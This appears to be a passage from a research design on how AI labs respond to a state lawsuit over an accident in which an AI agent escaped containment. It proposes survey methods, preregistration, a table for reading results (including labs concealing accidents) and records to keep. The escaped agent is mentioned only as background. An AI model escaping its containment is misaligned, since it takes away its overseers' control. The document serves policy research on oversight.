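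The same survey could measure concealment without requiring any manager to admit to it. Half the managers would see a list of four ordinary practices and say only how many their company follows. The other half would do the same with a list that adds a fifth practice, keeping an accident quiet on legal advice. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of the companies have followed the fifth practice.

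With this many choices, researchers could find whatever result they hoped for. Six outcomes, three ways of ranking exposure and four time periods allow 72 different tests, and at the usual 5% significance level three or four would look significant by luck even if no lab had responded. Researchers can prevent this by publicly registering a plan with one main outcome and one ranking. It is too late to register a plan for studying the months before the suit, but not for studying the first major ruling.

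### Reading the results

Several explanations could be true at once. For example, a lab can learn from an accident in July and fear a judgment the following year. The table lists each pattern, the explanation it best supports, and the main reason for doubt.

| What the study finds | What it supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| After the filing or a ruling, exposed labs improve containment more than others, with no such gap in safeguards the suit does not touch | Deterrence | Another event, such as the nonprofits' suit, affected the same labs |
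| Controls loosen after a dismissal | Deterrence that has ended | Competition grew at the same time |
| All labs improve soon after the accident, and little changes later | Learning from the accident | Labs may have foreseen a suit at once |
| Exposed labs improve between the first official letter and the filing, and little afterwards | Anticipation of a suit | Fixes prompted by the accident took months to build |
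| Labs disclose fewer accidents or publish stronger promises, while outsiders find as many accidents as before | Concealment | Outsiders may be searching harder |
| Exposed labs run fewer tests or admit fewer outside testers, and accidents per test do not fall | Over-deterrence | The tests they dropped may have been of little use |
| No gap between labs, with estimates precise enough to rule out a worthwhile one | No effect | All labs may have responded equally |
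| No gap between labs, with imprecise estimates | Nothing either way | |

With six labs, the last pattern is the most likely.

### What to record before the next accident

Some of the evidence will disappear unless someone collects it now. Labs replace their safety frameworks and model reports, so an archive should keep a dated copy of every version, including those from before July 2026. Researchers should also list the containment precautions each lab has described so far, and score exposure and the severity of past accidents before the outcome of California's case is known.

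Other records need the labs' cooperation. Each lab could deposit its planned release dates, number of agent tests and internal accident log with a trusted outside body every quarter, to be sealed for a few years. Labs might agree more readily if they did not have to publish the records during a lawsuit, though their lawyers would worry that a court could order them unsealed. Outside testers can log the access they request and the access they get. Insurers could save the questions and exclusions in each year's policies, without client names.

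Managers' expectations are the hardest thing to reconstruct, because anyone trying in 2029 to remember how likely a lawsuit seemed in 2026 will already know how the case ended. Researchers could run a short confidential survey this winter and repeat it every few months, asking managers at each lab to estimate the chance that a state will sue their company over an escaped agent within two years, and what they think it would cost.
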